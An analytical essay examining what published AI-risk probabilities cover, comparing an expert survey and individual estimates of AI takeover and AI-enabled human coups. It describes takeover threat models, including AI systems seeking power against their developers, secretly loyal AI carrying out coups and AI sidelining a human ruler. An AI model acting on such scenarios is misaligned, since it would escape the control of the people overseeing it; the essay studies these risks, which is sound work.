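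The top level covers everything from a $100 billion loss to a threat to humanity's existence. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the harm would be "catastrophic" even in a future where society flourished. Another thought that cyberattacks involving AI already exceeded the catastrophic level, which they took to be $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. A high probability of catastrophe in this study can therefore reflect ordinary crime and job losses as well as takeovers and plagues.

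### The probabilities

The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks that matter most here.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | Not stated | 9% |
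| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

The paper reports that mitigations lower the probability of AI pursuing its own goals by 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies about 17% without them.

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*. A computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the real answers, in which the same answer can appear more than once, and averages each panel. The interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. It measures how much the result depends on which experts took part, but it doesn't measure whether experts as a group are right.

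For power centralization, the interval is almost 13 points wide. If all 80 experts answered, that width implies a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is large for an average of 18%. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts probably gave low answers and a few gave very high ones.

Experts spread their points over five levels rather than choosing one, and the 18% is the average share they gave to the highest, "Catastrophic". The figure is easy to misread as the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive chart, *AI Priority Risk View*, encourages this mistake by describing its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic".

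### One coup under several headings

Suppose a president orders obedient AI systems to overthrow the constitution. This would most obviously fall under power centralization, which the study defines as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups". Under the full definition, this concentration leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality, but a coup might not have those effects.

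A human takeover carried out with AI also fits under "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as political strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons development. The heading includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and technical failure, so a takeover can qualify even if a human ordered it. The only doubt is whether a coup that kills few people is "mass harm".

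The coup may also fit other headings, depending on the president's methods. If he uses autonomous weapons or hacks the army's communications, it could count under weapons and cyberattacks. If he also floods the country with propaganda and tracks his opponents, it could count under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which covers the use of AI to manipulate political processes.

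An expert could count a coup ordered by the president as misalignment, even though the label seems wrong for an AI that is doing what the president wants. The risk's full name is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but its description also covers AI systems that act in conflict with "ethical standards", as an AI that helps overthrow a democracy does. One participant commented on this risk that a model "may be aligned to its user but not to society". If experts took this view, the misalignment figure would include a human takeover.

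| Test case | Power centralization | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coup | Yes | If the leader uses AI weapons or hacking | Yes, if a coup is mass harm | Only on a broad reading |
| Secret-loyalty coup | Yes | Same as for the ordered coup | Same as for the ordered coup | Arguably, because the AI betrays its users |
| Figurehead takeover | Yes at first, but unclear once AI rules | Same as for the ordered coup | Same as for the ordered coup | Yes |
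| Gradual concentration | Yes | Probably not | Possibly, through persuasion or political strategy | Only on a broad reading |

Some of the other headings describe causes of disaster. "Competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" covers regulation that doesn't keep up with AI. If a company skipped a safety check to beat a rival and so missed a secret loyalty in its AI system, an expert could attribute the resulting coup to either cause.

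Participants disagreed about whether a risk's rating should include harm it causes through other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of causing harm, because they thought the consequences of opaque AI systems should be counted under the risks that result from that opacity. Both approaches are reasonable, but only the first counts the same catastrophe more than once. Every risk is rated on the same severity scale, so a coup that ends in authoritarian lock-in can raise the figure for any of the 24 risks that an expert thinks contributed to it.

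Saeri and colleagues acknowledge some of this overlap in a footnote. They place a harm under weapons if a human has to wield the AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could happen equally through misuse, misalignment or accident. They add that the two categories overlap in practice, and that Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to its most relevant domain "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive". The definitions the experts saw didn't include the footnote's rule.

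The paper's supplement, however, says that the taxonomy "was designed to be mutually exclusive", and that experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but sorting documents is a different task from estimating probabilities. Slattery and colleagues could avoid double counting by putting each of their written descriptions in one category. An expert estimating the future considers each category in turn and asks what catastrophes it might cause, so she may count the same catastrophe more than once.

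### Why the figures can't be added

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other six at least 5%. The sum is therefore at least

18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%.

Using the actual figures for the five risks in the table raises the minimum to about 254%. Shares of a whole can't add up to more than 100%, so the 18% for power centralization isn't a share of the total risk from AI.

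If the risks were independent, so that one catastrophe made no other more or less likely, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₄),

where each p is the probability for one risk. With the minimum figures, this is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89.

The experts would then be predicting at least an 89% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stay above 10% and the other 19 stay at 5% or more, so the same calculation still gives at least 78%.

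Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall probability of catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from these figures, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), reports that the categories overlap and that readers shouldn't combine the probabilities into a single figure.

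An extreme example shows how far the calculation can go wrong. Suppose an expert expects a dictator to seize the world with AI in 10 of 100 equally likely futures, and no other catastrophe in any of them. She thinks all 24 risks would contribute to the dictator's success, so she gives each 10%. Her answers add up to 240%, and the formula for independent risks gives 92%, but she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10%.

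If the published figures all came from one consistent forecaster, her probability of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 could be anywhere from 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, to 100%. Asking the experts for that probability directly would have narrowed the range. If their average answer had been 40%, for example, dividing 254% by 40% would show that a typical catastrophe counted under at least six headings.

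### How much the ranking shows

The study's main ranking uses average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this is the average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. If an expert gives a risk a 60% chance of substantial harm, 30% of severe harm and 10% of catastrophic harm, her score for it is

0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5.

The top five risks score between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little. Competitive dynamics scores slightly higher than power centralization (3.49 to 3.47), although experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe. This can happen because the score treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor.

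The ranking by probability of catastrophe is also uncertain, because the interval for power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, contains the averages for the other four risks in the table. In addition, different experts rated different risks, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

A separate question avoids this last problem because every expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%). AI pursuing its own goals got 18%, according to the trade news site PPC Land. If everyone used all three choices, the average risk would get 12.5%. Power centralization ranks high on both measures, so these experts seem to consider it one of the more serious risks. It is less clear whether they worry about it more than about misuse or misalignment.

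In the ratings, a broad heading should score at least as high as any narrower one it contains. "Dangerous capabilities" ought to contain most catastrophes from weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, yet its rating of 21.5% is barely above the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If it contained both groups, nearly every misalignment catastrophe would also have to be a weapons or cyber catastrophe. More likely, experts interpreted the heading more narrowly than its definition, or the separate groups who rated these risks had different beliefs.

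When experts choose their top three, overlapping categories can split the vote. An expert who mainly fears a coup could choose power centralization alone, choose it along with weapons and dangerous capabilities, or choose only dangerous capabilities. In the last case, her fear of a coup would not count as a vote for power centralization.

### Markets, inequality and coups

The full name of the power centralization item is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". An expert could give it a high probability of catastrophe because she expects a few companies to take most of the profits from AI, even if she thinks a coup is impossible. The list has a separate risk for inequality and unemployment, so experts can also count economic harm twice.

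The experts' comments suggest that many of them were thinking about the economy. Saeri and colleagues published five excerpts on this risk, choosing comments that reflected patterns across several experts. One participant noted that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Others worried about poorer countries falling behind, AI companies buying up property, and big firms squeezing out start-ups. None of the five excerpts mentioned a coup. The closest to a takeover was a scenario in which three AI corporations sold data to a government that used it for surveillance.

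Five excerpts can't show what 80 people were thinking, but they make it risky to use 18% as an estimate of human takeover. The figure is an upper limit only if the experts considered takeovers and consistently counted those that fit the definition. Even then, the limit applies only to takeovers that became catastrophic by September 2030. An expert who expected a coup in 2035, once AI was far more capable, would have no reason to include it.

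Comparing each risk with itself across the two scenarios is more informative, because the category stays the same. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated probability of catastrophe from power centralization falls by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%. It falls by nearly half for AI pursuing its own goals and by almost three-fifths for competitive dynamics. The experts apparently expect these mitigations to be less effective against concentrated power than against the other two risks.

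This may not be true of coups. One participant explained that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and that antitrust law moves slowly. These are good reasons to expect large AI companies to keep their market power, but some safety measures could make a coup much harder. For instance, the alignment audits that Davidson and colleagues recommend could uncover a secret loyalty without making any AI company smaller.

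## What do individual researchers' published probabilities include?

Some researchers have published their own probability that AI ends in catastrophe, often called their *p(doom)*. A personal estimate should be clearer than a survey average, because one person decides what counts as a catastrophe, while survey respondents read the same question differently. Some personal estimates come with careful definitions, but others come from a few words in an interview, and people who quote the number usually leave out any definition.

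### Carlsmith's argument about misaligned AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith limited his estimate to misaligned AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
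2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and cause something like $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
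6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the results:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He published this 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. The report gives no later figure.

A coup that AI systems carry out on someone's orders is compatible with the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument but does not meet the fourth, which requires the systems' power-seeking to be unintended. Carlsmith acknowledges that "the intentions of designers might not be good", but treats this as part of the wider challenge of making AI go well, most of which he sets aside. His 5% estimate therefore excludes a future in which every AI system obeys its designers and one of those designers rules the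 world forever.

The exclusion is less clear when the person giving the order did not design the system. Suppose a company builds autonomous weapons for the army, and the president orders the weapons to arrest the members of parliament, which the company never intended. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives, but giving too much weight to the president's orders could be such a problem. But he also writes that he is concerned with disempowerment "imposed on us by artificial systems we've lost control over", and the president still controls the weapons. An ordered coup therefore falls outside his argument on the most natural reading.

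Whether the fourth premise also excludes a secret-loyalty coup depends on who counts as the AI's designer. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines that Bob wants to maximise paperclips and builds Fred, who has the same goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips, whatever anyone else thinks of the plan. By the same logic, an AI with a secret loyalty is aligned with the insider who gave it that loyalty.

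But if the designer is the whole company, most of the people who built the AI never intended its hidden objective. The coup can then satisfy the fourth premise, if it does enough damage, and might also satisfy the fifth. There Carlsmith writes of "~all of humanity", which allows a few exceptions, such as a dictator and his circle. He deliberately leaves intended behaviour vague, so his definitions don't settle whether the coup is included.

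A figurehead takeover satisfies every premise of the argument if the AI systems extend their control to the whole world, because nobody intended them to push the human ruler aside. Like an ordered coup, gradual concentration of power fails the fourth premise as long as the AI systems do what the firm or government wants.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and adds the word "misaligned" to the fifth, which then requires misaligned power-seeking to cause the disempowerment. The added word makes the estimate's limited scope easier to see, though Carlsmith had also stated it, writing that he was examining "a very specific type of worry" and that there were many others. His figure understates the danger only if it is quoted as the total risk from AI.

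### Ord's table of existential risks

Toby Ord published estimates for many dangers side by side in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They cover existential catastrophes over the following hundred years, and these are the largest of them:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
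| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. Ord's total includes unrecoverable dystopias, and he discusses dystopias that a small group forces on everyone else. A permanent world dictatorship therefore belongs in the total, but the table has no row for dystopias.

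A coup in which the AI follows orders doesn't belong in the AI row if "unaligned" means that the AI disobeys the people who control it. It could belong there if "unaligned" means "not aligned with the interests of humanity", because the AI would be helping to enslave humanity. The row for unforeseen risks isn't a good fit, since Ord had foreseen enforced dystopias, even if he hadn't foreseen every way that AI might bring one about.

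That leaves "other anthropogenic risks" as the most natural row for human takeovers carried out with AI. If all of them are there, their probability is at most 2%, and probably less, because the row also covers dystopias that come about without AI and dangers from other technologies. If some of them are among the unforeseen risks, the limit rises to about 5%. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the 2% could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6%.

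Ord still put the risk from AI at 10% in October 2023. He made the book's estimate for other risks six years ago, before much had been written about AI-enabled coups.

### What fills the gap between Christiano's 22% and 46%

Paul Christiano, whose essay "What failure looks like" supplied two of the scenarios in Clarke and colleagues' survey, published a set of probabilities in April 2023. He wanted to clear up confusion after people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

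The smaller figure is part of the larger one. Christiano's own breakdown gives four parts:

| Part | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows | 7% |
| Most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
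| Total | 46% |

The first two parts make up the 22%, and the other two make up the gap of 24 percentage points. Christiano also estimated a 20% chance that most humans die, consisting of 11% in which a takeover kills them and the 9% in the table. Adding this 20% to the 22% would count the 11% twice.

An ordered coup that leads to a permanent world dictatorship fits the last part best, because Christiano's examples of how humanity might ruin its future in that part include creating a permanent dystopia, along with driving itself crazy and making unwise commitments. If the dictator kills most of humanity while taking power, the coup counts toward the 9% instead. A figurehead takeover belongs in the 22%, because Christiano defines an AI takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share "our values" or care much about helping us.

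It is unclear whether that definition covers a dictator whose AI systems do all the governing. They share his values, but most people would not recognise those values as their own. Christiano adds that humanity has given up control over its destiny in an AI takeover, and nearly everyone under a dictatorship has also given up that control. He was probably thinking of AI systems that nobody controls. If so, the gap includes all the permanent human takeovers in the 46%, except those that later turn into AI takeovers.

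The gap is therefore only a loose upper limit on the chance of permanent human takeover. Christiano's figures are consistent with a chance of 1% or of 20%. Nothing he published shows how the final 15% divides between dictators and other mistakes, or how much of the 9% is wars of conquest. The 46% also excludes dictatorships that end. One reader of a chart based on Christiano's figures argued that a tyrant's thousand-year rule would be terrible but not irreversible if humanity then got another chance.

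Christiano thought these numbers had about half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said only the 15% for humans building AI that takes over had much to do with his job. For the rest, which includes human takeovers, he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing".

Another participant replied with his own figures. He thought there was a 40% chance that AI systems would become able to take over the world before anyone solved alignment, and a 10% chance that misuse would be existentially bad. He also kept 33% for futures that don't fit any of his categories, which left 67% for the ones that do. His totals were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for the unknown. The numbers match if he first took out the misuse and then applied the 40% to what was left:

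0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%, and 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%.

Misuse therefore accounts for the 7-point difference between his figures for takeover and doom. He was thinking of AI that is very good at creating weapons, so little of that difference may come from coups. A human takeover could just as well fall within the 33%, which works like an "other" option in a survey and is larger than his figure for doom.

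In another interview that spring, quoted in Futurism's *AI Caramba*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%, close to the 11% in his breakdown. He gave no probability when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. This conditional prediction about AI takeover doesn't update either the 22% or the 46%.

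### Recent estimates of AI takeover

In 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a 35% probability of an AI takeover within ten years. He didn't define takeover in that discussion, but he said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow one, and Greenblatt has defined the term precisely.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, published his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts an event as a takeover only if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. The systems must act egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no "other human group" may control them. He excludes cases where AI systems gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals.

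The condition about other human groups closes the loophole in Carlsmith's definition. Greenblatt doesn't count a secret-loyalty coup as an AI takeover because the insider and his allies control the AI, even though it may well act against its developer's intentions. The same applies when thieves steal an AI system and use it to seize power. A coup ordered by the developer's leaders fails the first condition. Only a figurehead takeover counts as an AI takeover, because the human ruler controls nothing.

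If Shlegeris uses the word the same way, his 35% includes almost no human takeovers, and his total for all takeovers could be considerably higher, though he hasn't said by how much.

Greenblatt's own estimates concern deaths. Given an AI takeover, he expects about 50% of people to die on average, and he puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%. He considers three causes:

- AI systems expand industry until humans can no longer live on Earth (about 15% for extinction);
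- AI systems kill people in order to gain or keep power (about 5%);
- AI systems actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them (about 4%).

These come to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

The extinction figure depends heavily on whether the AI systems care about humans at all. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even very slight concern might be enough for them to do it. He considers such concern about 85% likely. One reader found the argument reasonable but put the probability of such concern at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

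The 25% doesn't carry over to a human takeover, which would need its own estimate of deaths. Greenblatt's largest cause of extinction mostly disappears, because a dictator can't let industry make the planet uninhabitable unless he has somewhere else to live. Killing people to gain or keep power remains a cause, because it is as useful to a dictator as to an AI system.

### What did Amodei mean by "really, really badly"?

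Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much vaguer estimate. Asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei didn't mention extinction in his answer.

Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Taken literally, this and his 25% cover every outcome, so a permanent world dictatorship would presumably fall in the 25%. But so would a mediocre future with high unemployment, so his offhand remark is weak evidence of what he meant to include. Still, his words fit a human takeover better than the definition of p(doom) that Axios printed beside them does.

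Other journalists also supplied definitions. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* calls the outcome a "society-ending disaster", while Windows Central writes of AI "dooming us all". Three months before the conference, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) listed Amodei at 10–25% and defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. A dictator with obedient AI doesn't fit that definition, so whether Amodei's number includes human takeovers depends on which article a reader sees.

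The most recent version of Amodei's estimate, from June 2026, is a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse", according to a summary published with the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview. The phrase may be the summariser's. A stable dictatorship is not a collapse, so if Amodei chose those words carefully, he either left human takeovers out this time or, since the number had hardly changed, had never included them.

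According to Fortune (2026), he conceded in August that AI by its nature tends to concentrate power, because models perform better when more resources go into building them. He didn't attach a probability to this.

### One column for different events

Lists of p(doom) figures put estimates like these side by side. A short list in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Amodei at 10–25% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives no number and says only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

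Axios warns that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, but its list doesn't show which meaning each person uses. A second Axios article, from the same day, describes Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction, which would exclude almost every human takeover. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

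The two articles explain doom as the result of people using powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of it. Their examples of misuse are biological weapons, cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure. Axios mentions centralised power, but as something a rogue AI might bring about. Neither article makes clear that a person might use obedient AI to take over a country.

Sorting the estimates by definition groups them differently than sorting them by size. The last column of the table covers one event, in which someone uses obedient AI to establish a permanent world dictatorship and most people stay alive.

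| Estimate | Date | What the number is for | Does the dictatorship count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, over 10% | May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from unintended power-seeking by AI, by 2070 | No |
| Ord, 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | Probably not, but it counts in his total |
| Christiano, 22% | April 2023 | AI takeover | Probably not |
| Christiano, 46% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Yes |
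| Shlegeris, about 35% | 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | Probably not |
| Evan Hubinger, over 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | No |
| Amodei, 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Probably |

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of extinction within ten years at "over 10%". He is not necessarily less pessimistic than Amodei, whose 25% covers any terrible outcome at any time. Someone who thinks extinction has a 12% chance by 2036 could easily put the chance of that much broader event above 25%.

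Yoshua Bengio's estimate is relatively broad. In July 2023, the computer scientist gave about a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". He based this partly on a more than 50% chance that AI systems or humans would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. This explicitly includes human wrongdoing, but that could mean a massacre rather than a coup.

Christiano's entry in a list of estimates can depend heavily on which of his figures the compiler picks. At least one widely used online list enters him at 50%, his 46% rounded up, and gives his takeover and extinction figures only in a note. Another compiler could defensibly have written 22% for AI takeover or 20% for the death of most humans. Christiano's figure for AI takeover, the only event for which both he and Shlegeris gave a number, is lower than Shlegeris's, but listing Christiano at 50% and Shlegeris at 35% makes Christiano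 seem far more worried about AI.

A second column naming the event each person estimated would prevent most of these misreadings. The table would still have no figure for human takeover, because nobody in it estimated that separately. A few other people have directly estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

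## How likely is a human takeover with AI, and is it separate from AI takeover?

Very few people have published a probability for an AI-enabled human takeover. The figures that are easy to find come from Tom Davidson, lead author of Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, and from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts how advanced AI might develop. They estimated different events, and neither ran a survey or tournament.

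### Davidson's 10%

Davidson gave his figure in a July 2025 podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at "10% or something", according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. If he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, he would put the risk of a coup at around 2%.

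It is unclear whether the 10% includes the 2%. Suppose a president uses AI surveillance to dismantle American democracy in 2045, but would have dismantled it without AI too. That is a coup carried out with AI but not caused by it. If Davidson counted such cases in the 10%, then AI causes a coup in about 8% of futures, and Davidson might give a lower answer to a survey about coups "caused by AI" than to one about coups carried out with AI.

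The interviewer, Gus Docker, also asked about the next five years. The Future of Life Institute's topic list for the episode includes risk estimates for both periods, but Davidson gave no number for the shorter one. He said only that there was some risk, because AI might automate AI research within three years and leave a few people in control of superintelligent AI a year later. Earlier, Docker had asked whether one chief executive could plausibly end up controlling the world, and Davidson answered "A hundred percent." He was agreeing that it was plausible, but someone compiling estimates could mistake his answer for a forecast.

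A month later, in another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he again gave 10% for the United States and called the number "very made up". He gave no deadline this time, but that may not matter much because he expects the danger to pass. He thinks that if governments and armies come to rely on AI systems that maintain a balance of power, a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted it.

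Davidson also explained how he got to 10%. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. But a coup needs two further steps that he considers less likely than not. A leader has to decide to do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, before anyone has put checks in place, and the plan then has to work technically. Davidson suggested 40% for each:

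0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

He treated this as close enough to 10%. Then he wondered whether the total should be higher, perhaps by adding the chance of a coup by an AI company to the chance of one by a head of state. At 10% each, the total would be 20% if the two never occurred in the same future, and 19% if they were independent.

These figures apply only to the United States. Davidson thinks the risk is very large that a leader in China or Russia will use AI to complete his hold on power, but he gave no number for either country. The chance of an AI-enabled coup in at least one country must be at least as high as his figure for the United States, and is probably much higher. The chance that an American coup happens and then leads to control of the world must be lower than 10%, unless every such coup would lead to it.

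### A chief executive who rules the world

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Kastner (2025), gives a worldwide estimate. Assuming no AI takeover happens, the team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%. These guesses would be higher if they included small groups. They also leave out presidents and other heads of state, who Kastner says could seize power in a similar way.

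If an AI takeover has a 30% chance, 70% of futures avoid one, so the overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator is between 1.4% and 14%.

One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that secretly loyal AI would make enough difference. The commenter guessed that the CEO's odds of success were very low to begin with, and that subtle manipulation, such as manipulating social media, could multiply them by ten at most. A tenfold increase would, for example, raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 1%. The commenter had little confidence in this guess and said they knew little about how easily such manipulation shifts political power.

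| Source | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, July 2025 | About 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | None |
| Davidson, August 2025 | About 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | None |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | 2% to 20% | A chief executive becomes dictator of the world | None given | No AI takeover |

The two sources are not independent. Kastner writes that the scenario draws heavily on Forethought's paper, and thanks the paper's three authors for feedback. Any similarity between the two sources' estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

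Other writers discuss human takeover with AI without giving it a separate probability. 80,000 Hours considers the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning". In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If that doesn't happen, he sees an "additional 30% chance" that humanity's potential suffers permanent damage in some other way. The 30% covers partly misaligned AI, AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and disasters such as nuclear war. If it is a conditional probability, it applies to the remaining 80% of futures and adds 24 percentage points.

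The chance of a human takeover could be higher than those 24 points. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine after most successful coups, because a completely secure dictator has little reason to be brutal, so he would leave many successful coups out of the figure. He also doubts that a company could carry out a coup, since the chief executive would need help from the alignment team and security staff. Davidson would presumably reply that AI may have replaced most of those people by then.

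Forecasting platforms don't seem to fill the gap, because the coup questions that are easy to find there are about ordinary coups. Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) had three forecasters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024) defines a coup as the use of "illegal and overt tactics by a state perpetrator" to overthrow a country's chief executive. Applied to the United States, this definition would exclude a president who seizes total power, because he doesn't overthrow a chief executive. It would also exclude a coup by an AI company, which is not part of the state.

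### Adding human takeovers to AI takeovers

Suppose that in 30 of 100 equally likely futures, AI systems will take over the world unless something stops them. The other 70 are safe from AI takeover. In ten of the 100, a person uses AI to take over the world first and keeps control, which prevents an AI takeover. The number of futures that end in some kind of takeover depends on how many of those ten are among the 30.

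| Where the ten human takeovers come from | Human takeovers | AI takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 70 safe futures | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All 100 futures, in proportion | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Only the 30 futures heading for AI takeover | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Human takeover and AI takeover are what statisticians call *competing risks*. Whichever happens first removes the chance to observe the other, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of her cancer. A "30% chance of AI takeover" can therefore mean either the chance that AI will in fact take over or the chance that it would if no human took over first.

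If both figures describe what will actually happen, and each future ends in at most one takeover, they can be added. In the table's second row, this gives 27 + 10 = 37. But a forecaster who thinks only about AI may well report 30 instead of 27, and adding 10 to that gives 40, which is three too many. That total is correct only if every human takeover happens in an otherwise safe future.

Davidson told AXRP that his probability for AI takeover was also about 10%, but he didn't specify which meaning of the term he was using. His two figures put the chance of at least one kind of takeover between about 10%, if neither ever happened without the other, and about 20%, if they never both happened.

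The AI Futures Project's condition avoids this problem, because its figure applies only to futures without an AI takeover. If AI in fact takes over in 30% of futures, the total is

30% + 70% × 2% = 31.4%

at the low end of the team's range, and 44% at the high end.

### Does a successful coup show that AI is aligned?

Davidson had written that the case for working on AI-enabled coups is strong even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, one commenter replied that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, it might be the best thing that could happen. It would end the race between AI developers, which the commenter saw as the main source of AI takeover risk, and it would destroy only 10% of the future's value instead of nearly all of it. On this argument, making human takeover more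 likely is good as long as the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

The commenter assumed that human takeovers replace futures with and without an AI takeover at the same rate, as in the table's second row. In that row, the ten human takeovers prevent three AI takeovers and together do only as much harm as one AI takeover. If human takeovers replaced only futures without an AI takeover, they would prevent none, and no benefit would offset their harm.

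Lukas Finnveden, one of the paper's authors, thought the truth was closer to the table's first row. A leader who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power for him. He can't easily use people to keep it under control, because most people oppose what he is doing. A misaligned AI would therefore have an excellent opportunity to seize power for itself. If the AI gives him power instead, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway.

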